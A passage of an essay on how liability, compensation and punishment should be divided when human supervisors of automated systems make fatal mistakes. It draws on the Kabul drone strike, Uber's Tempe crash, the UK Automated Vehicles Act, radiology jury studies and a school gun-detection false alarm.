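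The civilian-protection organisation CIVIC reported that Said had also identified breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. It summarised his conclusion as "no wrongdoing or negligence", which is broader than JURIST's version. Criminal negligence normally means a gross departure from reasonable care, so someone cleared of it may still have been careless in the ordinary sense, which can be enough for discipline.

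No discipline followed the strike. *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021) reported that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had approved improvements proposed by the generals in charge of Central Command and Special Operations Command, neither of whom recommended punishing anyone. General Kenneth McKenzie of Central Command had publicly accepted responsibility for the strike in September. He could consistently accept responsibility and recommend no punishment, but he was also helping to decide whether anyone in his own chain of command was to blame, which is a good reason to give that decision to someone else.

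A Pentagon spokesman said there was not "a strong enough case" for "personal accountability". In The Hindu's *Kabul strike*, Aimal Ahmadi, who lost his three-year-old daughter, his brother and six nephews and nieces, asked how Americans would have reacted if the United States had lost a child.

The families did receive an admission of error, an offer of money and help with moving to the United States. The Pentagon made the offer in mid-October but did not specify an amount. AP's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021) reported in December that officials were still working on the payments. Justia Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021) observes that such delays can harm victims further, because they do not know when or whether help will come.

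In fiscal year 2019, the Pentagon offered 71 condolence payments in Afghanistan and Iraq, ranging from $131 to $35,000. Justia Verdict contrasts Kabul with a well-publicised American drone strike on a wedding celebration in Yemen, after which relatives received more than $1 million. It notes that high-profile cases often lead to high payments. If so, a family's payment depends partly on press attention, which has no bearing on how responsible the crew was or how much anyone was to blame.

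### War torts

Rebecca Crootof proposes replacing this discretion with a duty. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) began with autonomous weapons, which might destroy a village or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody could be criminally liable under existing international law. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) broadened the argument to all weapons, because soldiers also kill many civilians lawfully and unintentionally, and no person or state is liable for those deaths either.

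Crootof's remedy is an international system of "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm caused by lawful or unlawful acts in armed conflict. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. The law of war crimes would remain, and one strike could lead to both a prosecution and a compensation claim. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) considers how serious harm should be to qualify, how claimants should prove causation, and which defences states should have.

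Under such a system, the families in Kabul would have had to prove that an American strike killed their relatives, which the Pentagon admitted within weeks. They would not have needed to show that the crew was careless or the strike illegal. Compensation would have depended on responsibility for the deaths, and the supervisor would have paid nothing and faced no accusation.

Crootof also expects that the duty to pay would give states a reason to prevent civilian deaths. Suppose an extra check on each target would avoid one wrongful death for every 100 targets. A state that had to pay $1 million per death would save $10,000 per target by doing the check. If it paid only $35,000 per death, the top figure in 2019, it would save $350 per target, which might not cover the analysts' time.

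The main objection is that a treaty would least appeal to the states that would have to pay the most. According to Hathaway and Squires, the wars that the United States and its allies fought after September 2001 directly killed more than 400,000 civilians. A treaty would also take away the choice of whom to pay and how much, which governments keep when payments are voluntary. Supporters can point out that governments often justify these wars by saying that the local population will benefit. *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* argues that this justification is hard to reconcile with a legal framework that leaves the victims of lawful attacks unpaid. This gives such governments a moral reason to join, but it is unlikely to persuade many of them.

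Some critics may also fear that a fixed payment would turn civilian deaths into an ordinary cost of war, especially for a rich state. Continuing to prosecute war crimes alongside war torts would partly address this, since a commander could still go to prison for an intentional killing. A harder problem is that a state that pays for every death it acknowledges has a reason to acknowledge fewer. The coalition in northern Iraq already admitted only a small fraction of the civilian deaths that journalists later found, so a war torts system would need investigators independent of the paying state.

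### The safety driver in Tempe

Civilian supervisors have no combat immunity, and a court can hold them responsible for what they failed to notice. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator to intervene. Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit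 Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Vasquez had only a second to react because she had not been watching the road, so under the tracing principle the lack of time does not excuse her. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The investigators also criticised Uber. The company had switched off the car's original collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, and had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It could review recordings of operators at work but rarely did, and it had no effective measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of that complacency.

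Polk (2019), a county attorney, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. According to Fortune (2019), she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The charge was negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

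In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The offence does not require a death, so a driver who was just as reckless but left the pedestrian unharmed could also have committed it. The conviction therefore reflects blame for taking the risk, while the death was left to the civil settlement. Prosecutors might never have heard of the case, however, if Herzberg had lived.

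The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber put her in the car without a colleague, a crash was a matter of time. Both could be right, since Uber could predict that some operators would lose concentration and Vasquez could have put her phone away. The authorities said she was streaming a television show, but her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone and she was reading a messaging program Uber staff used for work. If Uber expected operators to read messages while the car was moving, it bears considerably more of the blame.

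The division of burdens resembles what Elish feared. Uber paid the family a private settlement and was not prosecuted, while the operator, who had no say in the car's design or the size of the crew, got a criminal record.

### When the person in the driving seat is immune

Britain has a different rule for cars that the government authorises to drive themselves. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person is the "user-in-charge" if the self-driving feature is on and they are in a position to control the car but are not controlling it. The user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, so if it runs a red light and kills someone, they are not guilty of careless or dangerous driving. This protection would not have covered Vasquez, whose car was a prototype.

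The immunity does not cover the driver's own condition or qualifications, so it is no defence for someone who is drunk or has no licence. It also excludes unpaid tolls, some parking offences, and cases where the user-in-charge deliberately tampered with the car so that it drives itself where it should not.

The person's duties return after a *transition demand*, which the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines as a demand from the car that the user-in-charge take control by the end of a set period. The immunity lasts until that period ends. After that, the user-in-charge can be guilty of driving offences again, even if they have not touched the wheel. The immunity still applies, however, if the offence results from the car's breach of certain conditions of its authorisation.

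The Act also provides for a driver who takes over just before a crash. Suppose the car swerves into the wrong lane and the driver takes control with two seconds left. The driver commits no driving offence if the collision results from what the car did and their own driving after taking over meets the standard of a careful and competent driver *in the circumstances*. A court would therefore have to ask what such a driver could do in two seconds. An investigator should ask the same about an air-defence officer, but no comparable statute requires it.

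In a criminal case, the person claiming immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, normally, that no transition period had ended. The car's records will usually settle both points, so that person may depend on data held by the manufacturer.

This rule follows blame fairly closely, because it would be unfair to tell people that they need not watch the road and then punish them for not watching. But on the Act's wording, the immunity also seems to cover someone who happens to see a child in the car's path, has time to brake and does nothing, even though that person could be seriously to blame. Parliament has accepted a few such results so that drivers have a clear rule they can understand before they set off.

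The victim's compensation does not depend on that line. Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024) explains that an Act of 2018 makes insurers pay people injured by an automated vehicle and then lets them recover the money from whoever is liable, so victims are paid quickly. Each authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer, which SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* describes as primarily responsible for offences while the car drives itself. This protects the driver and makes the company that can fix the software answerable to the regulator.

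None of this seems to protect any driver yet. The official text marked the immunity as not in force in August 2024. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (September 2026) describes the safety principles that will guide authorisation as still in draft. PACTS, a transport safety body, lists the Act's main regulations among the steps in implementing it.

### Radiologists who overrule the software

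A radiologist has no such immunity. A patient who sues must normally prove negligence, so in principle compensation depends on blame. If the claim succeeds, the doctor's insurer or the hospital usually pays. Researchers have used mock juries to test whether jurors apply the negligence rule differently when software detected what the doctor missed.

2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this with 1,334 American adults. Participants considered two lawsuits. One radiologist had failed to detect bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers randomly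 assigned each person to one of five versions. One did not mention AI, and the others gave varying information about an AI system that had examined the same scan.

In a study covered by AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable for missing an abnormality when the AI had found it. Telling them how often the AI made errors reduced this effect. One of the researchers warned that missing something the AI had caught could leave a radiologist in a worse position than missing it with no AI at all.

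The jurors had some reason to be harsher. A flag is extra evidence, and a doctor who dismisses it passes up a warning that an unaided doctor never gets. The value of that warning depends on how often the software is right. If it raises nine false alarms for every real bleed, a radiologist who overrules it will usually be right, but the jury hears only about the case that went wrong. Telling jurors the software's error rates gives them some of the context that hindsight removes.

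A later experiment kept the AI's advice the same and changed what the radiologist did. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding and the patient receives a blood-thinning drug. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the drug worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury.

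The researchers randomly assigned 282 participants to one of two versions of this story. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75 per cent of participants found a breach of the duty of care after the single reading, compared with 53 per cent after the double reading.

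Both radiologists made the same mistake and harmed the patient in the same way, so the difference reflects how careful they seemed. Reading the image before seeing the AI's result is also a sensible guard against automation bias. But a hospital could introduce double readings mainly to influence juries, and a two-second glance before the AI's result appears would satisfy the procedure without helping any patient. Even after two readings, more than half of the participants found against the radiologist.

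Neither study tested a case in which a human colleague, instead of the AI, had spotted the abnormality. A full test of Elish's claim would need that comparison to show whether jurors would be just as hard on a doctor who overruled a person. Reading a short hypothetical case is also very different from sitting through a trial.

If real jurors react the same way, radiologists have a legal reason to defer to every flag. They would then miss fewer abnormalities but order more unnecessary tests. Deferring to a gun-detection alarm can send armed police to confront a child.

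### The false alarm in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police drew guns on Taki Allen, a student sitting with teammates outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been holding a bag of crisps when a weapon detection system made by Omnilert flagged him. The school district's safety staff had cancelled the alert before police drew their guns.

According to the officials' timeline, which the Banner published, the system sent the alert at 7.04 in the evening, and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7.06. At 7.17 the school's principal, who did not know about the cancellation, reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7.23.

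The state's inspector general for education found that the system had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. The alert had gone to 15 people. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the video. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation message, and the principal noticed that message only after police had cleared the grounds. Investigators could not confirm that staff had attended the original training, because nobody produced attendance records.

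The principal passed the alert on 11 minutes after it had been cancelled, and checking for the cancellation would have taken seconds. Fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts the system had sent since 2023 required a call to the police. Someone who knew that would have had good reason to ask the safety office first, although the danger of ignoring a real gun in a school justifies acting on a fairly low probability. The principal tried to contact safety staff, which counts against a charge of indifference. Much of the fault seems to lie in a procedure that let one person revive an alarm that trained reviewers had cancelled.

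The district's main response was to retrain administrators and police. On 17 November 2026, Allen and three teammates sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. They say officers forced all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them unlawfully. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes their complaint that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols" to guard against false alerts.

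*A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) presents the case as a test for the whole industry. The students accuse Omnilert of negligence and allege that its human reviewers missed the error before forwarding the alert. Omnilert could reply that the district caught the error within two minutes and that the harm came from what the principal did afterwards. The students' best answer is that a company sending alarms to many phones at once should expect someone to miss the correction.

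If the negligence claims succeed, the court will have to divide the damages among the company, the district and the officials according to how much each is to blame. The students also want an order barring the county and its schools from using the system until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Such an order could protect other students without the court finding the principal personally to blame.

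## Should liability follow responsibility or blame?

The students in Baltimore County want the people and companies who were careless to pay for what happened to them, but after Flight 655 the United States agreed to pay without admitting that it was liable. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which approach suits a supervisor who makes a fatal mistake in a hurry. Some hold that nobody should bear a burden unless they are to blame. On what might be called the *two-track view*, supervisors owe compensation if they are responsible, but should be punished only if they are to blame. Others argue that people who take on such work accept liability for its results in advance, or that liability belongs mainly to commanders, institutions and states.

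Much of this debate grew out of a fear that autonomous machines would leave nobody to hold liable at all.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named that fear in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that if a machine keeps learning during use, its makers and operators cannot predict what it will do, so nobody can fairly hold them responsible for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

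Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines that an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom we could put on trial. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a type of weapon if we typically cannot hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot hold the designers responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it learned behaviour that they could not predict.
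3. We cannot fairly hold the commander responsible for a target that the machine chose by itself.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to fight with such weapons.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to deserve punishment for what they do.

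A human supervisor seems to fill the responsibility gap, and Sparrow accepts this for the short to medium term. But he expects faster combat to push people out of the decision, and he sees a version of the problem even while people still decide. A fighter pilot may have to act very quickly on moving icons that an AI has marked as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the AI marked an icon wrongly.

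The answer depends on what "responsible" means. For Sparrow, a morally responsible person is a proper target of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment. In that sense the pilot may well not be responsible. But the pilot chose to fire and had a duty to avoid killing the wrong people, so others can still ask the pilot to answer for the deaths. Someone may therefore still be responsible even if no one is to blame. Sparrow himself says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were, and a pilot who is not to blame can still tell them both.

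*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) draws similar distinctions. A *culpability gap* exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm. Two accountability gaps exist when people cannot explain their decisions to one another, or when public bodies cannot explain theirs to citizens. A fourth gap exists when people are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or unable or unmotivated to fulfil it. These gaps can occur separately. For example, the Pentagon's silence about the school in Minab leaves the public without an explanation even if somebody was plainly to blame.

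There is a gap in responsibility for a death only if nobody with a duty to guard against it made a decision that contributed to it. This is rare with weapons, because somebody decides to use them. Leveringhaus (2022) argues in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* that people who deploy an autonomous weapon know it may behave in ways they did not foresee, and choose to expose others to that risk. They are responsible for the result even though they could not have predicted it in detail. Whether they are also to blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable. Miller's (2025) policy note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, also denies that there is a gap in moral responsibility, even if there is one in law.

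Other philosophers accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame, but deny that this is troubling. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate, describes Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's comparison with a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a certain level of stress. If a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, and the agreed standard did not cover such storms, there may be nobody at fault. The officials who chose that standard can still explain why they accepted the risk, and the families of the dead can reasonably ask them to.

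Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, goes further and denies that there is even a gap in blame. He regards autonomous weapons as sophisticated tools, and holds that commanders have a duty to learn their limits and allow for them. His model is Captor, an American naval mine from the 1970s that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Because it could mistake a civilian ship for a submarine, commanders had to choose carefully where and when to lay it. A commander who trusts a weapon with a task beyond its abilities can be to blame through negligence or incompetence, even without malice. Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness" to Sparrow's complaint that this is unfair to commanders.

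He concedes more than he needs to. Blaming a commander who ignored a weapon's known limits is fair. It becomes unfair only when the commander tested the weapon, restricted its use and encountered a fault that nobody could have found. Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the rape and murder of an Iraqi girl and killed her family. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His superiors therefore had ample warning, so the example does not cover a commander faced with a hidden fault.

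### No burden without blame

We can extend Sparrow's point about fairness from punishment to every kind of burden. If an air-defence officer made every check that time allowed, we could not reasonably have asked the officer to do more to save the passengers. Taking the officer's money, rank or freedom would then penalise bad luck. People who do dangerous work for others can also plan their lives much better if they know that they will not be liable as long as they are careful.

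This is a powerful argument against punishing the officer but a much weaker one against compensating the families, because refusing to pay them does not remove the burden. A passenger's widow has lost her husband and perhaps most of her income, and she is as blameless as the officer. A rule that protects blameless people from burdens should not leave the whole burden on her.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the law needs a reason to take someone's money to cover a loss, but needs none to leave the loss with the person who suffered it. The state, however, is not a bystander, since its own interceptor caused the loss. The argument from luck is a reason not to make the officer pay, because one unlucky payment could bankrupt him or her, but that reason does not apply to the state.

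### Accepting liability in advance

People often take on liability by agreement. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must repay it if the friend cannot, despite having done nothing wrong. Oimann describes a similar proposal by the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, which she calls "blank check" liability. After learning of the risks, a person would agree to be responsible for whatever a military robot did. Champagne and Tonkens have in mind senior figures, who accept the burdens of high office along with its privileges.

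Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose a more demanding version, which they call a *moral gambit*. People who design, develop or use an autonomous weapon know that it may do something nobody intended. If they go ahead, they hope it will not, but accept moral responsibility if it does, including any blame, as a judgement on their own character. The choice must be voluntary and informed. It cannot simply come with a job, and nobody can order a subordinate to make it. The institution must also help, for example by buying systems whose workings people can interpret and by telling users what they need to know about how those systems were made.

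Taddeo and Blanchard accept this gambit for weapons meant to disable equipment or to stop people without killing them, provided the risk of accidental death is as low as possible. They reject it for weapons meant to kill, because the person who accepts responsibility would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, and even soldiers, who may have given up their right not to be killed, have not agreed to die because someone else lost a gamble.

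That objection is right about consent, but it could rule out too much. An artillery officer who knows that some shells will land in the wrong place also accepts a risk to people who never agreed to it. Taddeo and Blanchard can answer that an unpredictable choice of target is worse than an unpredictable point of impact. But a supervisor who approves an AI system's recommendations also relies on choices of target that may be wrong in ways nobody predicted. Their argument is most convincing as a claim about when it is permissible to impose a risk. A supervisor's willingness to take responsibility does not make it more acceptable to expose a stranger to danger, because the evidence and the stakes have to justify that risk.

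Accepting responsibility in advance also cannot make someone blameworthy. A mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence does not deserve it by offering. Similarly, signing a form that accepts blame for any mistaken launch does not make an officer careless if a hidden fault causes one. Agreement can justify a duty to pay, to explain or to give up a command, but it cannot justify punishment.

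Agreement to accept liability is a weak reason to impose it when the person agreeing has little choice, which is also when commands would find it most useful. A minister who chooses to buy a targeting system has other options and good advice, while a 20-year-old operator who must sign a form accepting liability or lose the posting has neither, and a conscript cannot refuse at all. If such signatures transferred liability, a state could protect itself by having its least powerful personnel sign.

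### Commanders, institutions and states

One argument for placing liability higher up than the supervisor is that the people with the most control should bear the most liability, which seems reasonable. The supervisor of a fast system decides whether to press a button, while other people decide what the system does, how long each review lasts and what happens if nobody responds. They also have time to think about those decisions.

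A longer article by Miller (2025) develops this idea without excusing the supervisor. Miller distinguishes responsibility, blameworthiness and liability. In his example, a soldier reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies close-up images and correctly confirms it, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. Each of them is responsible for their own part, and all of them are jointly responsible for the man's death, because each acted towards a goal that they shared and none could reach alone. Miller calls this *collective responsibility*, but it belongs to the individuals jointly, not to a group mind.

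The institution decides separately whom to hold to account, and it might decide that only the commander formally answers for the strike. Miller thinks that institutions can close many supposed gaps by redesigning roles. If no post includes a duty to check whether a target database is current, the institution can create a post with that duty, and the person who fills it will be answerable for the check.

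Miller applies this to weapons with a supervisor on the loop. In one kind of case, there is enough time and information to judge each target, so the people who can override the weapon are responsible for each decision. In another, so many aircraft attack at once that nobody can judge them separately, but the operator can still stop the whole engagement and is responsible for failing to do so when required. In the hardest case, a single attacker is close to civilians, and the operator can physically press the override but has no time to make an informed judgement. Here Miller holds the commanders who decided to deploy the weapon jointly responsible for what it does. This is a sensible response to time pressure, because they were the last people who could think about the decision properly.

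Miller also suggests that institutions or military units could be criminally liable. This liability might cover members who failed to prevent or report what others did, and commanders would face heavier punishment than their subordinates. He limits it to members who were culpable, which protects an analyst who did the job properly. But he would make the punishment depend largely on how serious the outcome was. That makes luck a factor again, because two units that ran equally reckless reviews would face very different penalties if only one happened to hit a school.

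States are the last resort for liability. Leveringhaus points out that armed conflicts are usually fought by states and writes that "the buck stops there". He gives the example of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. The United States compensated the people affected even though Bales had acted outside the chain of command. Prosecutors also charged him with murder, and the state's payment did not replace his punishment.

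### Repair follows responsibility, punishment follows blame

The two-track view tries to explain why both of those reactions to Bales were right, and what should happen when there is nobody like Bales to punish. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The family of someone who died wrongfully has a claim to repair, whether or not anyone was at fault.
2. The cost of the death should therefore not simply stay with the family.
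3. Being responsible for the death is a fair ground for making someone else bear that cost.
4. Punishment condemns a person, so it is fair only if that person is to blame.
5. Compensation should therefore follow responsibility, and punishment should follow blame.

**The claim to repair** comes from what the victim lost. The passengers on the airliner had a right not to be killed, and the officer's excuse, however good, does not make up for their loss. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker did nothing wrong but still owes the owner for the furniture. If people can owe compensation for harm they were entitled to cause, the families' claim does not depend on whether the officer was justified or merely excused. The family of someone killed by lightning may need help just as badly, but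 no one infringed the victim's right, so they can claim only the help society offers everyone.

**Moving the cost** does not require a responsible person to pay. A government could support every bereaved family from general taxation, as many already do in part. This might work well for deaths at home, but it is much less fair across borders, because Iran's taxpayers would pay for the effects of American missiles. Families would also receive money without learning who caused the death or why.

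The most controversial premise is that responsibility is a ground for payment. It relies on comparing a conscientious driver with a pedestrian, neither of whom is at fault. The driver chose an activity that he knew could hurt someone, while the pedestrian had no part in that choice. If one of them must bear the cost, it is fairer for the driver to bear it. This gives him a reason to pay that the pedestrian lacks, but only a modest one. It would not justify ruining him if someone else were also responsible and could pay more easily.

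Punishment differs from compensation even when the sums are equal. A criminal fine of $10,000 expresses condemnation, while a court order to pay $10,000 for a broken fence need not. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe that condemnation as one purpose of punishment, along with discouraging others. Even if discouraging others were the only purpose, the threat of punishment could not lead officers who already make every possible check to make more. It could only make them reluctant to fire or to serve at all.

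Oimann argues that compensation schemes settle who pays but cannot satisfy victims' desire for retribution. She draws on the philosopher John Danaher, who predicts a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm that a machine caused but find no suitable person. She is right to distinguish repairing a loss from punishing a wrong, but people's desire to punish does not make anyone deserve punishment. If the officer was careful and the fault was hidden, the officer should not be punished. The danger is that frustrated people will punish whoever is nearest. A prompt and full explanation may reduce that pressure, and families are owed one anyway.

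Discipline can follow from either blame or responsibility. A reprimand or a loss of rank condemns the officer, so it requires blame. Moving an officer away from a console doesn't require blame when the purpose is to protect the people whose lives depend on the next decision. A blameless officer who can no longer sleep after shooting down an airliner may need other work, but should keep the same pay and rank.

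### Can an operator pay for a state's mistake?

An operator earning $60,000 a year would need more than 1,000 years to earn the $61.8 million that the United States agreed to pay over Flight 655. If responsibility is a ground for payment and the person who pressed the button is responsible, the two-track view seems to imply, absurdly, that this person should pay that sum.

Liability follows responsibility only if responsibility determines how much each party pays as well as why. Many people can be responsible for one death, and Oimann notes that each person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it, so another principle has to divide the cost. The obvious considerations are who controlled the risk, who benefited from taking it, and who can spread the cost so that it ruins nobody. In a military case, all three favor making the state pay. It chose the system, wanted the protection,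 and can divide $61.8 million among millions of taxpayers. For a detection system in a hospital or school, they usually favor making the institution or the manufacturer pay.

Critics could say that this turns the two-track view into the view that institutions should bear all liability. The two views do agree on who should pay most of the compensation. But under the two-track view, the operator still owes the families an honest account and can be punished for recklessness. The views also differ when the operator causes the harm deliberately, because a state that has compensated the victims of someone like Bales could fairly try to recover some of the money from him.

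### Could a command buy excuses with speed?

Suppose a command cuts the time for each review from ten minutes to five seconds. Its supervisors can no longer check anything, so each has a good excuse when a strike kills the wrong person. If prosecutors look only at supervisors, the command's decision leads to more mistaken killings but makes a conviction less likely.

The two-track view removes much of the benefit. The supervisors' excuses do not reduce the compensation, because it never depended on their fault, and a faster pace that causes more deaths increases the total owed. The commander also cannot use the supervisors' excuse of time pressure, having had perhaps months to set the pace.

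The law offers less protection than this moral reasoning, because a commander is not generally liable for a subordinate's honest mistake. Legislators would need to create an offence that applies directly to the commander, such as knowingly ordering a pace that prevents feasible checks when delay would endanger nobody. Miller's idea of redesigning roles could make such an offence easier to prove. Before a campaign began, a named officer would have to certify how long each check takes and that the schedule allows for it. An officer who knowingly signed a false statement could not later claim that nobody had decided the pace.

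### Does excusing haste reward it?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that the more people can legitimately avoid blame, the less reason they have to work for safety, attention and skill. If haste counts as an excuse, supervisors may have less reason to slow down, and some will exaggerate how rushed they were.

The warning matters most for supervisors who control their own pace, and time pressure does not excuse them. They include someone who hurries when they could defer a doubtful target and a radiologist who rushes through routine scans to leave early. Time pressure excuses only people who could not slow down, and threatening them with prison would not give them more time.

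The incentive has to reach the people who can change the pace of approvals, and compensation alone may not reach them. If a national treasury compensates the families, the general who demanded faster approvals may be unaffected. A government could charge the payments to the command's own budget, or consider wrongful deaths when it decides on promotions. Both measures could tempt a command to hide deaths, so someone outside the command would have to count them.

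### How penalties change the decision to fire

Penalties affect which risks supervisors take as well as how carefully they work. The air-defence officer's threshold was 66 per cent when a mistaken launch would kill 290 people and a missile that got through would kill 150, assuming the officer considered only those deaths. Suppose the officer also fears prison, and this fear weighs as heavily in the decision as 350 deaths. If the law punishes only mistaken launches, a mistaken launch counts as 640 deaths instead of 290, and the threshold rises to 640 / 790, or about 81 per cent. If the law punishes only failures to stop a missile, a missile that gets through counts as 500 deaths instead of 150, and the threshold falls to 290 / 790, or about 37 per cent.

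The table shows what the officer would do with an alarm alone, and with an alarm and an independent signal.

| What the law punishes | Officer's threshold | Alarm alone (39%) | Alarm and signal (76%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mistake | 66% | Hold fire | Fire |
| Mistaken launches only | 81% | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Missed missiles only | 37% | Fire | Fire |
| Both, with the same penalty | 56% | Hold fire | Fire |

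Both one-sided policies lead to more deaths. An officer who is afraid to fire at 76 per cent causes about 46 more deaths on average than one who fires, and an officer who is afraid to hold back at 39 per cent causes about 117 more than one who waits. Even an equal penalty for both mistakes pulls the threshold for firing towards 50 per cent, because it gives the officer the same personal reason to avoid each mistake although one kills nearly twice as many people.

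All of these policies punish outcomes. A court could instead punish officers only for decisions that the evidence did not support. It would then spare an officer who fired at 76 per cent, even if the target was an airliner, and could punish one who fired at 39 per cent, even if the target was a missile. The threat of prison would no longer push a careful officer towards firing or holding fire. This is a practical reason to make punishment follow blame, and it should appeal even to people who care more about preventing deaths than about what anyone deserves.

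Investigators seldom examine a reckless launch that happened to destroy a missile. Officers know this, so they may lean towards whichever mistake attracts less attention. Reviewing a random sample of decisions, including those that turned out well, would partly correct this bias.

In target approval, the pressure usually favours approving. A supervisor who rejects a target slows the operation and may annoy a commander the same day, while a mistaken approval may never come to light. If an armed force acknowledged as small a share of its mistakes as the coalition in northern Iraq did, punishing every acknowledged mistake would still cover only about 3 per cent of the total. Making the penalty more than 30 times as harsh would restore the expected penalty for a mistake, but it would be very unfair to the few people who were caught. Finding more of the mistakes would be fairer and more useful.

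### How much proof each burden needs

A court that is unsure what a supervisor did faces the same kind of choice as the officer who is unsure about a track. It could wrongly impose a burden or wrongly withhold one, and the proof it requires should reflect how bad each error would be.

| Burden | If imposed by mistake | If withheld by mistake | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal punishment | An innocent person loses their freedom and good name | A guilty person escapes punishment | Beyond reasonable doubt |
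| Dismissal or loss of rank | A capable person loses a career | A careless supervisor stays in post | Balance of probabilities, with especially careful scrutiny |
| Temporary removal on full pay | A capable person does other work for a while | An unfit supervisor may kill someone else | Reasonable grounds |
| Compensation from the state | Taxpayers pay a claim they did not owe | A bereaved family receives nothing | Balance of probabilities, with early payments on reasonable grounds |

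The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold formula implies that a court should convict only if it is at least 10/11, or about 91 per cent, sure of guilt. No court uses such a figure, but the calculation explains why criminal proof must be strong. Strong proof also matters to victims' families, since convicting the wrong person may end the search for the real offender.

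Errors over compensation are more evenly balanced. If wrongly paying $100,000 is as bad as wrongly withholding it, the threshold is 50 per cent, the ordinary civil standard. But the sum matters far more to a bereaved family than to a state. If refusing a valid claim is three times as bad as paying an invalid one, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. This lower threshold supports quick, modest payments for funerals and lost wages while an investigation continues. It is harder to defend for a final settlement, because such a low standard would encourage false claims and could use up money meant for real victims.

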